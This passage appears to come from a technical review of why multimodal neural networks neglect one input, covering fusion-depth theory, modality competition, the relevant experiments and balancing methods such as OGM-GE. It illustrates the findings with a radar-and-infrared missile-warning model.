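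When trained on 70 examples, fewer than the 100 input dimensions, the late-fusion network first learned the faster modality and then began to overfit it, fitting accidental patterns in the training examples. During this unimodal phase, its training loss hardly changed while its error on new data rose.

Engineers commonly guard against overfitting by early stopping, keeping the version of the network with the lowest error on held-out data. In this case, that version came from just after the network had learned the first modality and before it had learned the second, so early stopping would select a network that depends on one input. Training until the network had learned both meant that it had already overfitted the first, and its error could be higher than a unimodal network's. The early-fusion network didn't have this problem with the same 70 examples, because it learned both modalities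 before serious overfitting began.

### Later fusion and the noisy-digit test

In a network with many layers, joining the modalities only at the last layer gives the same time ratio as the two-layer formula, because the extra depth slows both branches equally. Joining them earlier shortens the relative delay. By the time the network has learned A, the weights in the shared layers after the fusion point have already grown, which gives branch B larger gradients. Smaller initial weights lengthen the absolute delay, but when the modalities join at an intermediate layer, they lengthen the time needed to learn A even more, so the ratio falls.

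Zhang and colleagues tested how fusion depth affects nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. Each example contained two digit images, A and B. Noise corrupted image B in 60 percent of the examples and image A in 20 percent, and the remaining 20 percent had two clean images. They recorded when the network reached 50 percent accuracy from each image alone, with a blank in place of the other, and divided the later time by the earlier one. The table gives averages over five random starts. The plain networks connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, and the convolutional ones scan an image with small filters.

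| Layer at which the images join | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.90 | 3.38 | 6.38 |
| Convolutional network | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 2.53 |

This is good evidence that late fusion prolongs the unimodal phase outside linear networks, especially as the researchers used a standard software default for the initial weights instead of the theory's tiny values. But the effect depends heavily on the architecture. In the convolutional networks, fusion at any of the first three layers caused almost no delay. The networks also eventually learned from both images. The test didn't vary the correlation between the inputs, so it doesn't check that part of the formula.

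### When early fusion fails

Early fusion might look like the obvious remedy, but it can cause lasting neglect when the two inputs need different kinds of processing. Zhang and colleagues showed this with the target

y = x_A + XOR(x_B)

Here x_A is one number and x_B is a pair of values, each +1 or −1. XOR (exclusive or) depends on whether the two values differ. Neither value alone helps predict the target, so a network has to learn a nonlinear combination of them. The networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

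Two-layer late-fusion networks always learned the task. In the early-fusion networks, each first-layer unit received all three numbers, and early in training the units' weights turned toward the direction most correlated with the target. When x_A had a large variance, this was nearly the direction of x_A. Some networks then got stuck in a solution that used only x_A. Late fusion avoids this because some units receive only x_B, so x_A can't affect the direction they learn.

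Zhang and colleagues suggest that fusing the inputs at an early layer helps the network learn from both at once, while fusing them at a later layer helps it extract different features from each. Radar returns and infrared images probably need different processing, which would lead designers to fuse them later and so lengthen the unimodal phase.

### Competition from a random start

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that, for a particular kind of data, joint training of a nonlinear late-fusion network can leave one encoder close to its random starting point even when the network makes no training errors.

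Their data have K classes, and each class has its own feature in each modality. A product category, for example, might have a typical shape in pictures and a typical word in descriptions. The data in modality r are

Xʳ = Mʳzʳ + ξʳ

The columns of Mʳ are the K class features, which are orthogonal. The entries of zʳ give the strength of each feature in one example, and ξʳ is noise. In this sparse-coding model, most entries of zʳ are zero. The feature of the correct class is usually the strongest, but with a small probability μ_r it is weaker than stray features of other classes, and modality r is then called "insufficient" for that example.

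For each class, the network has m units per modality. Each unit's response depends on the overlap x between its weights and the input, and the network sums the responses from both modalities to score the class. The units use a smoothed ReLU that grows as xᵠ near zero, with q at least 3. The function is so flat there that a unit with a weak response also learns very little.

Let Γ be the largest overlap between a class feature and any of the units meant to detect it. Early in training, each step changes it roughly as follows:

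Γ ← Γ + ηAΓᵠ⁻¹

Here η is the learning rate and A is a factor of roughly constant size. Growth accelerates as Γ increases, so small initial differences become large. For example, if q = 3, A is the same for both modalities, and the initial overlaps are 0.011 and 0.010, the smaller overlap has reached only about 0.1 when the larger reaches 1. The initial 10 percent lead has become tenfold. Under the exponential growth of a two-layer linear network, it would have stayed at 10 percent.

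Once the units of the leading modality respond strongly, the loss starts to fall, but the other modality's overlap stays near its initial level until training has nearly converged. Huang and colleagues call this modality competition, with a winner and a loser for each class.

Three results describe the outcome after enough training, for a sufficiently large number of classes:

- A network trained on modality r alone makes no training errors and has a test error of about μ_r, so it fails almost only where its data are insufficient (Theorem 5.1).
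- A jointly trained network also makes no training errors. But each modality has a real chance of losing, and the encoder of a losing modality, tested alone, has a test error of at least 1/K (Theorem 5.2).
- If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins, the joint network's test error is approximately p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ (Corollary 5.3).

Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe an error of 1/K as almost random guessing. Random guessing among K classes has an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 1 percent, while guessing would give 99 percent. The bound doesn't show that the losing encoder has learned nothing, but it still matters because the theory assumes μ_r is much smaller than 1/K.

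The weighted average in the corollary can't be lower than the smaller of μ₁ and μ₂, so joint training can't do better than the best unimodal network. In an invented example, modality 1 is insufficient in 2 percent of cases, modality 2 is insufficient in 10 percent, and modality 1 wins with a probability of 0.9. The joint network's error is then about 2.8 percent. A network that could rely on whichever modality was sufficient would fail only when both were insufficient, which would happen in 0.2 percent of cases if the two problems are independent.

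The weaker modality sometimes wins because initial overlaps are random. Which modality wins a class depends on the initial overlap multiplied by a factor for signal strength, so one unit with a large initial overlap can make up for a weak signal. Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker modality wins with probability at least about m⁻ᶜ, for some constant c, even when the other modality's signal is far stronger. That probability falls as m grows, but not exponentially fast.

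They also trained networks to classify products from pictures and text. After joint training, the picture encoder's accuracy fell to zero on some classes, including "fabric" and "business", that a picture-only network had recognized with some success. The text encoder had similar failures. This is consistent with modalities competing and different ones winning for different classes, but it is weaker evidence that the random start decides the winner. Testing that would require repeating the training from many random starts. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) bases a method on this idea, using unimodal training to set the starting weights before joint training begins.

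### Shared neurons after fusion

The theories so far concern encoders that fail to learn or learn late. In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) instead study the fusion head, the layers that combine the encoders' features. Neurons there can be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features.

Suppose one neuron responds both to a useful infrared feature and to noise in the radar data. Reducing the neuron's weight would suppress the noise but also lose the infrared feature. Keeping the weight preserves the noise, which can cancel the benefit of useful radar features elsewhere in the network. Using radar more then does little to reduce the training loss, so the network ends up depending on infrared.

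Chaudhuri and colleagues calculate a minimum for the share of neurons that mix modalities. With m modalities whose encoders produce d₁, …, d_m features, it is

m(m − 1) d_min² / (d₁ + … + d_m)²

where d_min is the smallest of these numbers. They describe this as quadratic growth in the number of modalities, but the denominator grows too. If all the encoders are the same size, the minimum is 1 − 1/m, which is one half for two modalities, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. The formula therefore predicts a lot of mixing with only two sensors and a slow increase after that.

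They attribute the mixing to a tendency of gradient descent to change weights along only a few independent directions, so that features share neurons even in a large network. The bound behind this argument assumes that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the answer. They acknowledge this limitation, and real sensors rarely meet the assumption. The theorem about interference also has a problem. It concerns pairs of features that cancel each other, defined as pairs whose mutual information with the answer adds up to zero although at least one feature is informative. Mutual information is never negative, so no pair can satisfy this definition as written. The theorem is better read as a description of a plausible mechanism than as a proof.

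The experiments are more persuasive. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained networks on hospital records to predict deaths and readmissions. They compared an encoder that received gradients only through the fusion head with a copy that also had its own prediction task. The copy did better, and its advantage grew with the number of modalities. That growth fits their theory, but most accounts of modality neglect would also predict that direct training helps.

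A second experiment tests the mechanism more specifically. The researchers increased the strength of the modality that the network would otherwise have dropped, and measured the rank of the combined features, meaning the number of independent directions they used. At about four times the normal strength, the rank fell sharply, to below that of an encoder trained alone. It fell much less if they first trained the neglected encoder to imitate the surviving modality's encoder (knowledge distillation). Their own more direct method for separating features raised the AUC for predicting deaths from 0.920 to 0.938 in the strongest existing model they tried. These results connect the loss of rank with neglect, though they don't directly show noise and useful features sharing a neuron. Distillation would also be poorly suited to missile warning, because a radar encoder trained to imitate an infrared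 one provides a less independent check.

For multimodal language models, *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) also locates the failure after the encoders. It argues that the later layers can access only information that lies in directions similar to those of text, so speech or image details can be present in the features but have no effect. Additional training on an emotion task raised task accuracy by 44.5 percent but probe accuracy by only 7.5 percent, so most of the relevant information was apparently available before that training. This supports the explanation for that model but doesn't rule out slow or failed encoders in networks trained from scratch.

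### Where the theories disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Linear layers, fusion at any depth | One nonlinear layer per modality, late fusion | Any encoders followed by a fusion network |
| Data | Any covariances, one numerical target | Many classes, each with a feature in both modalities | Equal unique information in every feature, for the main bounds |
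| Main cause | Unequal covariance with the target | Signal strength and random initial weights | Noise and useful features in the same neurons |
| Result for the neglected input | Learned late, or never if redundant | Encoder stays near its start | Useful features lose their effect after fusion |

Researchers often combine the first two theories. For example, Vo and colleagues attribute the unimodal phase to the competition in which a network learns only some of its modalities. But calling it a phase implies that the network will eventually learn from the other input, while Huang and colleagues' theorem implies that it may not.

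Much of this disagreement probably comes from the data. When the target is x_A + x_B and the inputs aren't redundant, learning A leaves an error that only B can remove, and that error eventually trains the second branch. In Huang and colleagues' model, either modality is enough for almost every example, so the one learned first removes nearly all the training error, much as a perfectly redundant input does in the linear theory. The other encoder learns even more slowly from the little error that remains because the units' response is flat near zero. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because an input that needs 152 times as long as the first will usually still be unlearned when training stops.

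A more useful difference between the theories is what determines which input the network neglects. In the linear theory, the data determine the dominant input, so retraining from another random start should give the same one. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the dominant input can change between runs, and between classes within one run. Training several copies of a warning model from different random starts would help to tell the theories apart. If the dominant sensor changed between copies, a test of one copy would be poor evidence about another, even one trained on the same data.

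Huang and colleagues' proof requires a large number of classes, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that only decides between "attack" and "no attack". It could be more relevant to a model that also identifies many types of missile.

### What linearity and small initial weights exclude

A linear network gives each input a fixed weight. It can't rely on infrared at night and another sensor by day, or learn that one sensor's reading matters only in combination with the other's. The time-ratio formula therefore can't predict how quickly a network would learn such a rule.

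The assumption of small initial weights is just as important, because a network that starts far from zero may not pass close to the saddle points. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended the analysis to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. They found that the best solution for a small network can be a saddle point for a larger one, so training may pass through a series of increasingly complex solutions with plateaus between them. They also note that the same architecture can learn without plateaus from different initial weights. Networks built from encoders already trained on other data are even further from the conditions the theory assumes.

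The 2025 analysis also helps connect the two earlier theories. In linear networks, plateaus arise because the data make some directions grow faster than others, which resembles the linear theory of unimodal bias. In networks whose units respond quadratically to their weights, plateaus arise because some units start ahead of others, which resembles competition from a random start. A realistic network could well have both mechanisms.

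All these theories also assume some form of gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer training rule used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions have about the same size. In linear networks, a simplified version learns all directions at the same speed and avoids the saddle points. Muon would probably shorten the unimodal phase, since a small gradient in the radar encoder could still produce a large step.

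That doesn't mean it would lead to better use of both inputs. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images in which a handwritten digit and the position of one bright pixel both indicated the answer, then tested them on images where the two conflicted. The network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent followed the digit more often, and the one trained with the Muon optimizer followed the pixel more often. The training data were identical, so a formula based only on the covariances in the data couldn't have predicted both results. However, the experiment used two features of one image rather than data from two sensors.

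## Controlled training experiments

Much of this research began with an experiment that measured accuracy, not reliance. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognize 400 human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips. Their inputs were the video frames, the sound, and optical flow, which records how parts of the picture move between frames. They trained one network on each input alone, then late-fusion networks on every combination. The table gives the accuracy on held-out clips.

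| Inputs | Joint network | Best unimodal network |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Flow and sound | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (frames) |

Every joint network did worse than a network with fewer inputs. This was surprising because a joint network can always match the best unimodal one by giving no weight to features from the other inputs. Training didn't produce that solution.

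Wang and colleagues attributed the joint network's worse performance to overfitting. The network for frames and sound had nearly twice as many parameters as the frames-only network, and it fitted the training clips better but did worse on new ones. Sound also overfit faster than frames, so no single training schedule suited both. Stopping training early left the frame encoder undertrained. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, put the joint network only 0.3 points ahead of the frames-only network, and joining the inputs at a middle layer put it 0.2 points ahead.

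Even in 2019 the result depended on the task. On mini-AudioSet, where the labels describe sounds, the joint network had a mean average precision (a score for ranking the right clips highest) of 36.5 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for sound alone and 22.1 percent for frames alone. On videos filmed in kitchens, adding sound raised accuracy on verbs from 56.6 to 57.4 percent but lowered it on nouns from 36.4 to 34.8 percent.

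Later experiments have had similarly mixed results. In *SiMO* (2026), a detector jointly trained on lidar (laser ranging) and cameras did worse than lidar alone. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) also found that plain joint training left one modality far behind and generally did worse than the alternatives. In the broadest comparison, *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), Rheude, Eils and Wild rebuilt 19 multimodal methods and tested them on nine datasets under the same tuning rules. The methods did not reliably beat the best unimodal network. None of the original papers they surveyed had met their tuning standard, which probably exaggerated some earlier gains from extra inputs.

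Huang and colleagues attribute the gap that Wang's team found to modality competition. But the gap could also have the opposite cause, because a network that overfits the soundtrack may rely on sound too much and so lose accuracy on new clips. Researchers have to measure a network's reliance on each input to find out which ones it neglects.

### Repeating the training

Wu and colleagues trained many networks on each of three tasks, varying the random starting weights and the learning rate. For each network, they calculated the conditional utilization rates (the share of accuracy lost when one input is withheld) and subtracted one rate from the other. A difference of zero means balanced use, and a difference near 1 or −1 means only one of the inputs helps the other's branch.

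| Dataset | Task | Inputs | Unimodal accuracy | Networks | Average difference (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured-and-gray MNIST | Recognize 10 digits | Coloured image, gray image | 41%, 99% | 80 | about 0.3 |
| ModelNet40 | Recognize 40 kinds of 3D object | Front view, rear view | 89%, 88% | 27 | about 0.1 |
| NVGesture | Recognize 25 hand gestures | Colour video, depth video | 78% for the better one | 60 | about 0.4 |

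On all three tasks, many individual networks were far from balanced. The averages understate this because networks that favor opposite inputs cancel out. The averages also include networks trained at learning rates that a developer would have rejected after a quick trial, so they describe the training procedure better than they describe a typical finished model.

The most informative part of the study is a control in which Wu and colleagues gave the network two identical inputs, such as two identical gray digits or two identical views of an object. Neither copy could be clearer, easier to learn or more informative than the other. Single networks still relied heavily on one copy, but the favored copy varied from run to run, and the average difference in reliance was about zero.

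A large imbalance can therefore arise without any difference between the inputs. The learning rate can't explain which copy the model relies on more either, since it is the same for both. That leaves chance events in training, chiefly the random starting weights.

This is better evidence for Huang's account of competition than the product experiment in the same paper, because it repeats the training and removes every difference in the data. In a two-layer linear network, two identical inputs would usually end up with fairly similar weights, so something in the real networks made small leads grow. It may not be exactly the mechanism in Huang's proof, because the proof assumes late fusion, while Wu's networks exchange information between branches at several layers.

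When the two inputs were different, the average was no longer zero, so the data made one direction more likely but did not determine the result of each run.

Wu and colleagues explain the imbalance with their "greedy learner" hypothesis, which is that a network relies on the input it learns from fastest. They estimated learning speed from the size of the gradients relative to the weights, and found that the differences in speed had much the same distribution as the differences in utilization. This supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish which caused the other, or whether the starting weights caused both.

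### What accuracy reveals and what it hides

Wu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ordinary joint networks with that of the best unimodal ones, averaging over three runs. For the gesture task, they made the comparison both with networks that started from random weights and with networks pretrained on Kinetics.

| | Coloured digits | 3D objects | Gestures, random start | Gestures, pretrained |
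|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unimodal network | 99.14% | 89.34% | 77.59% | 78.98% |
| Joint network | 45.26% | 90.09% | 79.81% | 83.20% |

Each example in the digit task pairs a gray digit with a coloured version of it. By design, colour strongly predicts the digit in the training data, so that most sevens might be green, for example, but hardly predicts it in the test data. A network given only the gray images got 99 percent right, and one given only the coloured images got 41 percent. The joint network received both and scored only a little above 41 percent.

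The coloured images also contained the shape of the digit, so the colour-only network could have learned to read it, but it learned the easier clue instead. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* reports a similar result with a different fusion method. A network that joined the two sets of features scored 53.3 percent, below both the gray-image network (99.3) and the coloured-image network (60.4).

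The joint digit networks fitted their training examples perfectly. If the test digits had kept the same link between colour and label, the networks would probably have scored well and nobody would have noticed that they neglected the gray images. A warning model trained on simulated attacks could similarly learn to rely on infrared and neglect radar if the simulator gave every attack an infrared feature that real attacks lack. Testing the model on more output from the same simulator would not reveal the fault.

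On the other two tasks, the joint networks beat the best unimodal networks despite the imbalance. The gain on 3D objects was only 0.75 points, not much more than the spread between runs, but the pretrained gesture network gained more than four points. A joint network can therefore be accurate, and even outperform each sensor alone, while neglecting one input.

*BalanceBenchmark* reports a similar result for CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions with their faces and voices. The joint network did better than either its audio half or its video half tested separately. But each half did worse than a network trained on that input alone, and the gap was larger for video.

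### A penalty that increased the imbalance

Engineers often limit overfitting by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. Wu and colleagues tested L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values:

L′ = L + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

Here L is the ordinary loss, the θs are the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty drives many weights almost to zero. The researchers trained three networks on the 3D objects at each of ten values of λ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. The networks used the two views less evenly as the penalty removed more weights, and the imbalance increased markedly once λ reached 10⁻⁵.

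A likely reason is that two views of one object contain much of the same information, so a second set of weights to extract it adds to the penalty but barely reduces the error. If so, the effect should be strongest for sensors that usually agree, as infrared and radar would in most training examples of a real attack. The result suggests that a standard remedy for the overfitting that Wang's team diagnosed can make a model neglect one input even more. However, it comes from one dataset and one kind of penalty, and other ways of limiting overfitting may behave differently.

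### Classes that one encoder stopped learning

A network can also neglect an input for some answers but not others. Huang and colleagues found this in a product classification experiment much larger than the tests on digits and gestures. They used about 600,000 products for training and 10,000 for validation, each with a photograph and a title. Two six-layer transformers of the same design processed the photographs and titles. The network added the transformers' features and passed the sum to a linear classifier.

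After joint training, the researchers tested each encoder separately with a linear probe. The picture encoder had zero accuracy on some classes, which means that it had not learned them, not that the joint network underused good features. Both encoders also performed worse overall than encoders trained alone, and the joint network performed worse than the best unimodal network.

The results for individual classes are weaker evidence than the overall decline. Huang and colleagues show just the ten classes at each extreme, where accuracy differed most between text and pictures, and the picture-only network was only moderately accurate on classes such as "fabric". The data are also private, so other researchers can't check how common such losses were. The finding still matters for testing, because average accuracy can be high even when an encoder has learned nothing about a few classes. A missile-warning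 model might use radar well for one type of missile and not at all for another.

### Temporary faults with lasting effects

Photographs and titles differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a network favor one of them. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, avoided this problem by splitting small photographs in half. One pathway in their network received the left half and another received the right half. Later layers added the features from both pathways and classified the object. The halves are equally informative on average, so a consistent preference for one side must come from how the researchers trained the network.

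They began by blurring the right half, shrinking it by a factor of four and enlarging it again. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), they removed the blur and trained for another 180 epochs with both halves sharp. To see which half each unit in the last layer responded to, they held the right half fixed and measured how much the unit's output varied as the left half changed, then did the reverse. If these variances are V_L and V_R, the relative source variance is

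(V_L − V_R) / (V_L + V_R)

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 only to the right half, and 0 equally to both.

Without blur, most units responded about equally to both halves. After a long enough period of blur, they responded almost entirely to the left half, and 180 epochs of training on good data didn't reverse this. Kleinman and colleagues call the early part of training a critical learning period, by analogy with animals that never recover full sight in an eye that was impaired when they were young.

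Accuracy also fell, and fell further the longer the blur had lasted. But the loss was much smaller than the change in the units, because the network could usually recognize an object from its left half. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore badly underestimate how one-sided the network had become.

The linear theory also doesn't fully account for the lasting effect. In simulations of deep linear networks, Kleinman and colleagues found that disabling one input could stop the network from learning another one early in training, because the two inputs shared a layer. Those networks eventually recovered, but realistic nonlinear networks didn't recover in the time allowed, and the damage was greater in deeper ones.

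A second fault disrupted the relation between the inputs but left each input intact. During the early epochs, the researchers paired the left half of one picture with the right half of another and trained the network to name one of the two pictures, chosen at random. After a long period of this training, the units had split into those that responded only to the left half and those that responded only to the right. The network still responded to both halves but had not learned to combine them.

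That did little harm on photographs, but much more on a task that required comparing two inputs. Kleinman and colleagues gave a transformer two frames from the same Kinetics clip, taken at slightly different times, so that it could detect motion only by using both. They mixed in frames from unrelated clips for a fixed period and varied when that period began. Mismatches early in training lowered the final accuracy by up to 20 percent.

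Early mismatches did much less damage when the researchers first trained the transformer on another task, filling in hidden patches of the two frames, before teaching it to recognize actions. It could fill in the patches partly by using the other frame. Like distillation, though, this task may suit missile warning poorly, because it emphasizes what the sensors have in common.

The blur experiment is closer to how a missile warning network might be trained. Developers might well start with good infrared recordings and a crude radar simulation, and improve the simulation later. If the results carry over, the better radar data could come too late for the network to benefit fully from it, and restarting from new random weights would be safer than continuing to train the old network.

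### Twenty-five starting points

In *Critical Learning Periods*, Kleinman and colleagues advise against training encoders separately before joining them, because the encoders may then fail to learn information that lies only in the combination of inputs. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* reached a more favorable conclusion about separate training after testing how its length affects final accuracy. The paper used 6,698 emotional clips from CREMA-D for training and 744 for testing. It took an audio encoder and a visual encoder, each at five stages of unimodal training, and started joint training from all 25 combinations. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

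| Audio epochs before joint training | 1 visual epoch | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| 25 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 76.9 |

Most of the improvement, 15 to 20 points, came from the first 50 epochs given to the slower-learning visual encoder. Some of this gain may reflect more total training, because the joint phase was not shortened to compensate.

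With 200 visual epochs, increasing the audio encoder's separate training from 5 epochs to 25 reduced the joint network's final accuracy from 83.0 to 76.9 percent. A benefit from extra training can't explain this drop. It would be expected if a head start for audio held back later learning from the pictures, although an audio encoder that had begun to overfit could have a similar effect.

The exact best combination means little because several of the best starting points are practically tied. With 744 test clips, an accuracy of about 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper also reports a peak of 83.7 percent in its text, but the highest value in its table is 83.1. The random split almost certainly put the same actors in the training and test sets, which could raise all the scores. To avoid this, Rheude and colleagues kept each person's recordings on one side of the split.

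The researchers also tried to explain why some starting points work better than others. Before joint training, they estimated how much information about the emotion was unique to each encoder's features and how much was available only from both together (synergy). Final accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.806 with the imbalance in unique information and 0.680 with synergy. Because the researchers set the starting points, the experiment is good evidence that the starting point affects accuracy. The evidence for the information-based explanation is only correlational, and its 25 data points come from ten encoders, so it is less certain than the reported p-values imply.

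The disagreement about separate training probably comes from differences between the tasks. A viewer can often recognize an emotion from a face or a voice alone, so well-trained separate encoders provide most of what that task requires. Motion between two frames isn't present in either frame, so training encoders on single frames doesn't teach them to detect it. Missile warning resembles both tasks. Each sensor can provide evidence of an attack by itself, but checking whether a radar track fits the place and time of an infrared plume requires data from both.

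The order of training can determine which input dominates. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) studied small transformers that label a new example after being given a series of labeled ones. When training began with one modality and added another later, performance depended mainly on the data in the original modality. When training included both from the start, performance depended mainly on the other modality, which came directly before the label in each example. The paper concludes that the asymmetry is not a fixed property of the modalities.

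### Small networks and large systems

In the strongest of these experiments, the researchers changed only one thing in the training, such as adding a period of blur, so the results are good evidence of cause within the networks they tested. The sizes of the effects are much less general. The 54-point gap on coloured digits depends on how closely the dataset's designers tied colour to the label, and the loss of up to 20 percent on video depends on how long the mismatches lasted.

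Larger models may behave differently from small ones. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) examined models that learn to produce images, interpret images and process language with one set of parameters. Simple tasks in one modality improved performance in the others, while complex tasks competed for the model's capacity and did more harm than good. Sharing the attention layers, which relate parts of the input to each other, helped each modality benefit from the others. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process each part separately, reduced the competition. A large warning model could therefore balance radar and infrared better or worse than a small one, depending on choices that the small experiments didn't vary.

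The test data also differ from operational data. The digit, object and gesture datasets contain many examples of every class, whereas a warning system has to detect an event it has never recorded. None of these experiments can be used to estimate the probability that such a system would make little use of its radar data.

Repeated training is the hardest part of these experiments to copy at full scale. Wu and colleagues could train 80 networks on digits to see how far the balance varied between runs. The developers of a large fusion model may be able to afford only one or two full training runs. They could then measure the reliance of the model they had, but they would know little about the reliance another run would produce.

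## Experiments that try to balance training

Most methods for preventing modality neglect change the gradients, either by slowing the encoder that is ahead or by strengthening the training signal to the one that is behind. Many raise accuracy on some datasets, but it is much less clear that the trained network's output then depends on both inputs.

### The main methods

The best-known method, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2022, slows the training of the leading modality. It is called on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalization enhancement (OGM-GE). At each training step, it estimates how much each modality contributes to the score of the correct answer. If audio contributes more than video, the method multiplies the audio encoder's gradients by a factor below 1 and leaves the video encoder's gradients unchanged. The "generalization enhancement" adds random noise to limit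 overfitting.

Slowing audio preserves for longer the errors that video could learn to correct, but it gives the video encoder no new errors to learn from. A separate loss for each modality does:

L = L_fusion + γ(L_audio + L_video)

L_fusion is the ordinary loss, L_audio and L_video are the errors of predictions made from audio alone and video alone, and γ sets the weight of these two errors. Even when the combined prediction is perfect, the video-only prediction can still be wrong, so the video encoder can keep learning.

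This works only if each separate prediction depends on only one input. Wu and colleagues gave each branch its own loss, but the colour branch could still reduce its loss by using depth information from the fusion modules.

Other methods change which encoder learns at a given moment. ReconBoost updates the encoders one at a time and encourages each to correct the others' errors. Modality dropout withholds one input at random during training, so the network sometimes has to predict from the other alone.

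Adding losses can create a conflict, because a step that reduces the combined loss may increase the video-only loss. MMPareto treats this as multi-objective optimization and weights the gradients so that a step reduces both losses as far as possible. The name refers to a Pareto optimum, a point where no loss can fall without another rising.

### Rebalancing by learning speed

Wu and colleagues designed an algorithm that intervenes only when the network is learning much faster from one input. It compares two sets of weights for each branch: the branch's own weights, which process its input, and the fusion weights that bring in information from the other branch. It measures the relative size of an update to a set of weights θ with gradient G as

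μ = ‖G‖² / ‖θ‖²

The algorithm adds these up over training. For the branch that reads modality m₀, let M₀ be the total for its own weights and M₀′ the total for its fusion weights, and define M₁ and M₁′ in the same way for the other branch. The difference in learning speed is

d = log(M₀′/M₀) − log(M₁′/M₁)

A positive d means that the network is learning faster from m₁. Training then proceeds as follows:

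1. For the first pass through the data, train normally and keep the totals.
2. After each later normal step, calculate d. If its size is within a set tolerance, continue normally.
3. If d is positive and above the tolerance, take five rebalancing steps for m₀. In these steps, the fusion modules rescale the m₀ branch's features by average factors from earlier steps, not by factors computed from the current example. The branch gets no information about that example from m₁ and has to reduce its error using its own input. If d is negative, do the same for m₁.
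4. Take a normal step and check again.

Wu and colleagues compared this guided version with a random one. After the first pass, the random version picks each step at random, either a normal step or a rebalancing step for one of the two inputs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Coloured digits | 3D objects | Gestures, random start | Gestures, pretrained |
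|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 45.26 | 90.09 | 79.81 | 83.20 |
| Random rebalancing | 74.07 | 91.36 | 79.88 | 82.64 |
| Guided rebalancing | 91.01 | 91.37 | 80.22 | 83.82 |

Guided training had the highest average on every task, but only the gain on digits was large. The gesture gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points were smaller than the spread between runs. The digit task also favors a balancing method because it includes a misleading colour clue. Even there, guided training scored lower than the network given only gray digits, which reached 99.14 percent.

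The gray branch inside the guided network reached 99.16 percent accuracy when tested alone, so its encoder had learned the task almost perfectly. The full network was less accurate because it averaged that branch's prediction with one from the coloured image. In this case, rebalancing fixed the gray encoder's training, but the misleading coloured image still made about 8 percent of the answers wrong.

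On gestures, guided rebalancing reduced the average difference in utilization between depth and colour only from about 0.4 to 0.3. Random rebalancing reduced it to about 0.1, with slightly lower accuracy than guided rebalancing. The comparison is rough because the utilization averages cover networks trained at many learning rates, while the accuracy figures come from one rate. Still, a developer who chose between the two methods by accuracy would have selected the less balanced networks.

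### Strengthening the lagging encoder

In November 2026, Vo and colleagues tested a method that strengthens the lagging encoder's gradients. It turns the accuracies P of their linear probes into a multiplier s for each encoder m:

w_m = (P_max − P_m) / (P_max − P_min + ε)

s_m = min(1 + αw_m, 2)

The best encoder has w = 0 and keeps its normal gradients, while the worst has w close to 1, so with α = 0.75 its gradients grow by about 75 percent. With two modalities, the weaker encoder gets almost the full boost whether it trails by 30 points or by one, because the constant ε only prevents division by zero. The boost therefore barely fades as the two encoders become equally good, contrary to what Vo and colleagues write.

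The method was tested on eight datasets and had its largest effect on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, where ordinary networks favor audio. Ordinary joint training reached 61.59 percent, the boost alone 62.72, OGM-GE alone 69.14, and the two together 71.45. With 15 runs each instead of the original five, the boost's contribution on top of OGM-GE fell from 2.31 to 1.60 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.59 to 2.62. The effect is probably real, but most of the improvement came from slowing the training of audio.

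On the four datasets with little imbalance, the boost alone had the highest average in the main comparison, but it led the best rival method by only 0.04 to 0.32 points. Vo and colleagues also selected the best training epoch by test accuracy, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

On AVE, a set of clips of everyday events, combining the boost with OGM-GE raised accuracy by 0.69 points when the encoders were pretrained but lowered it by 4.56 points when they started from random weights. The boost alone helped slightly in both cases, so OGM-GE caused the drop. With only about 3,300 training clips, both encoders were probably undertrained, and holding either one back made this worse.

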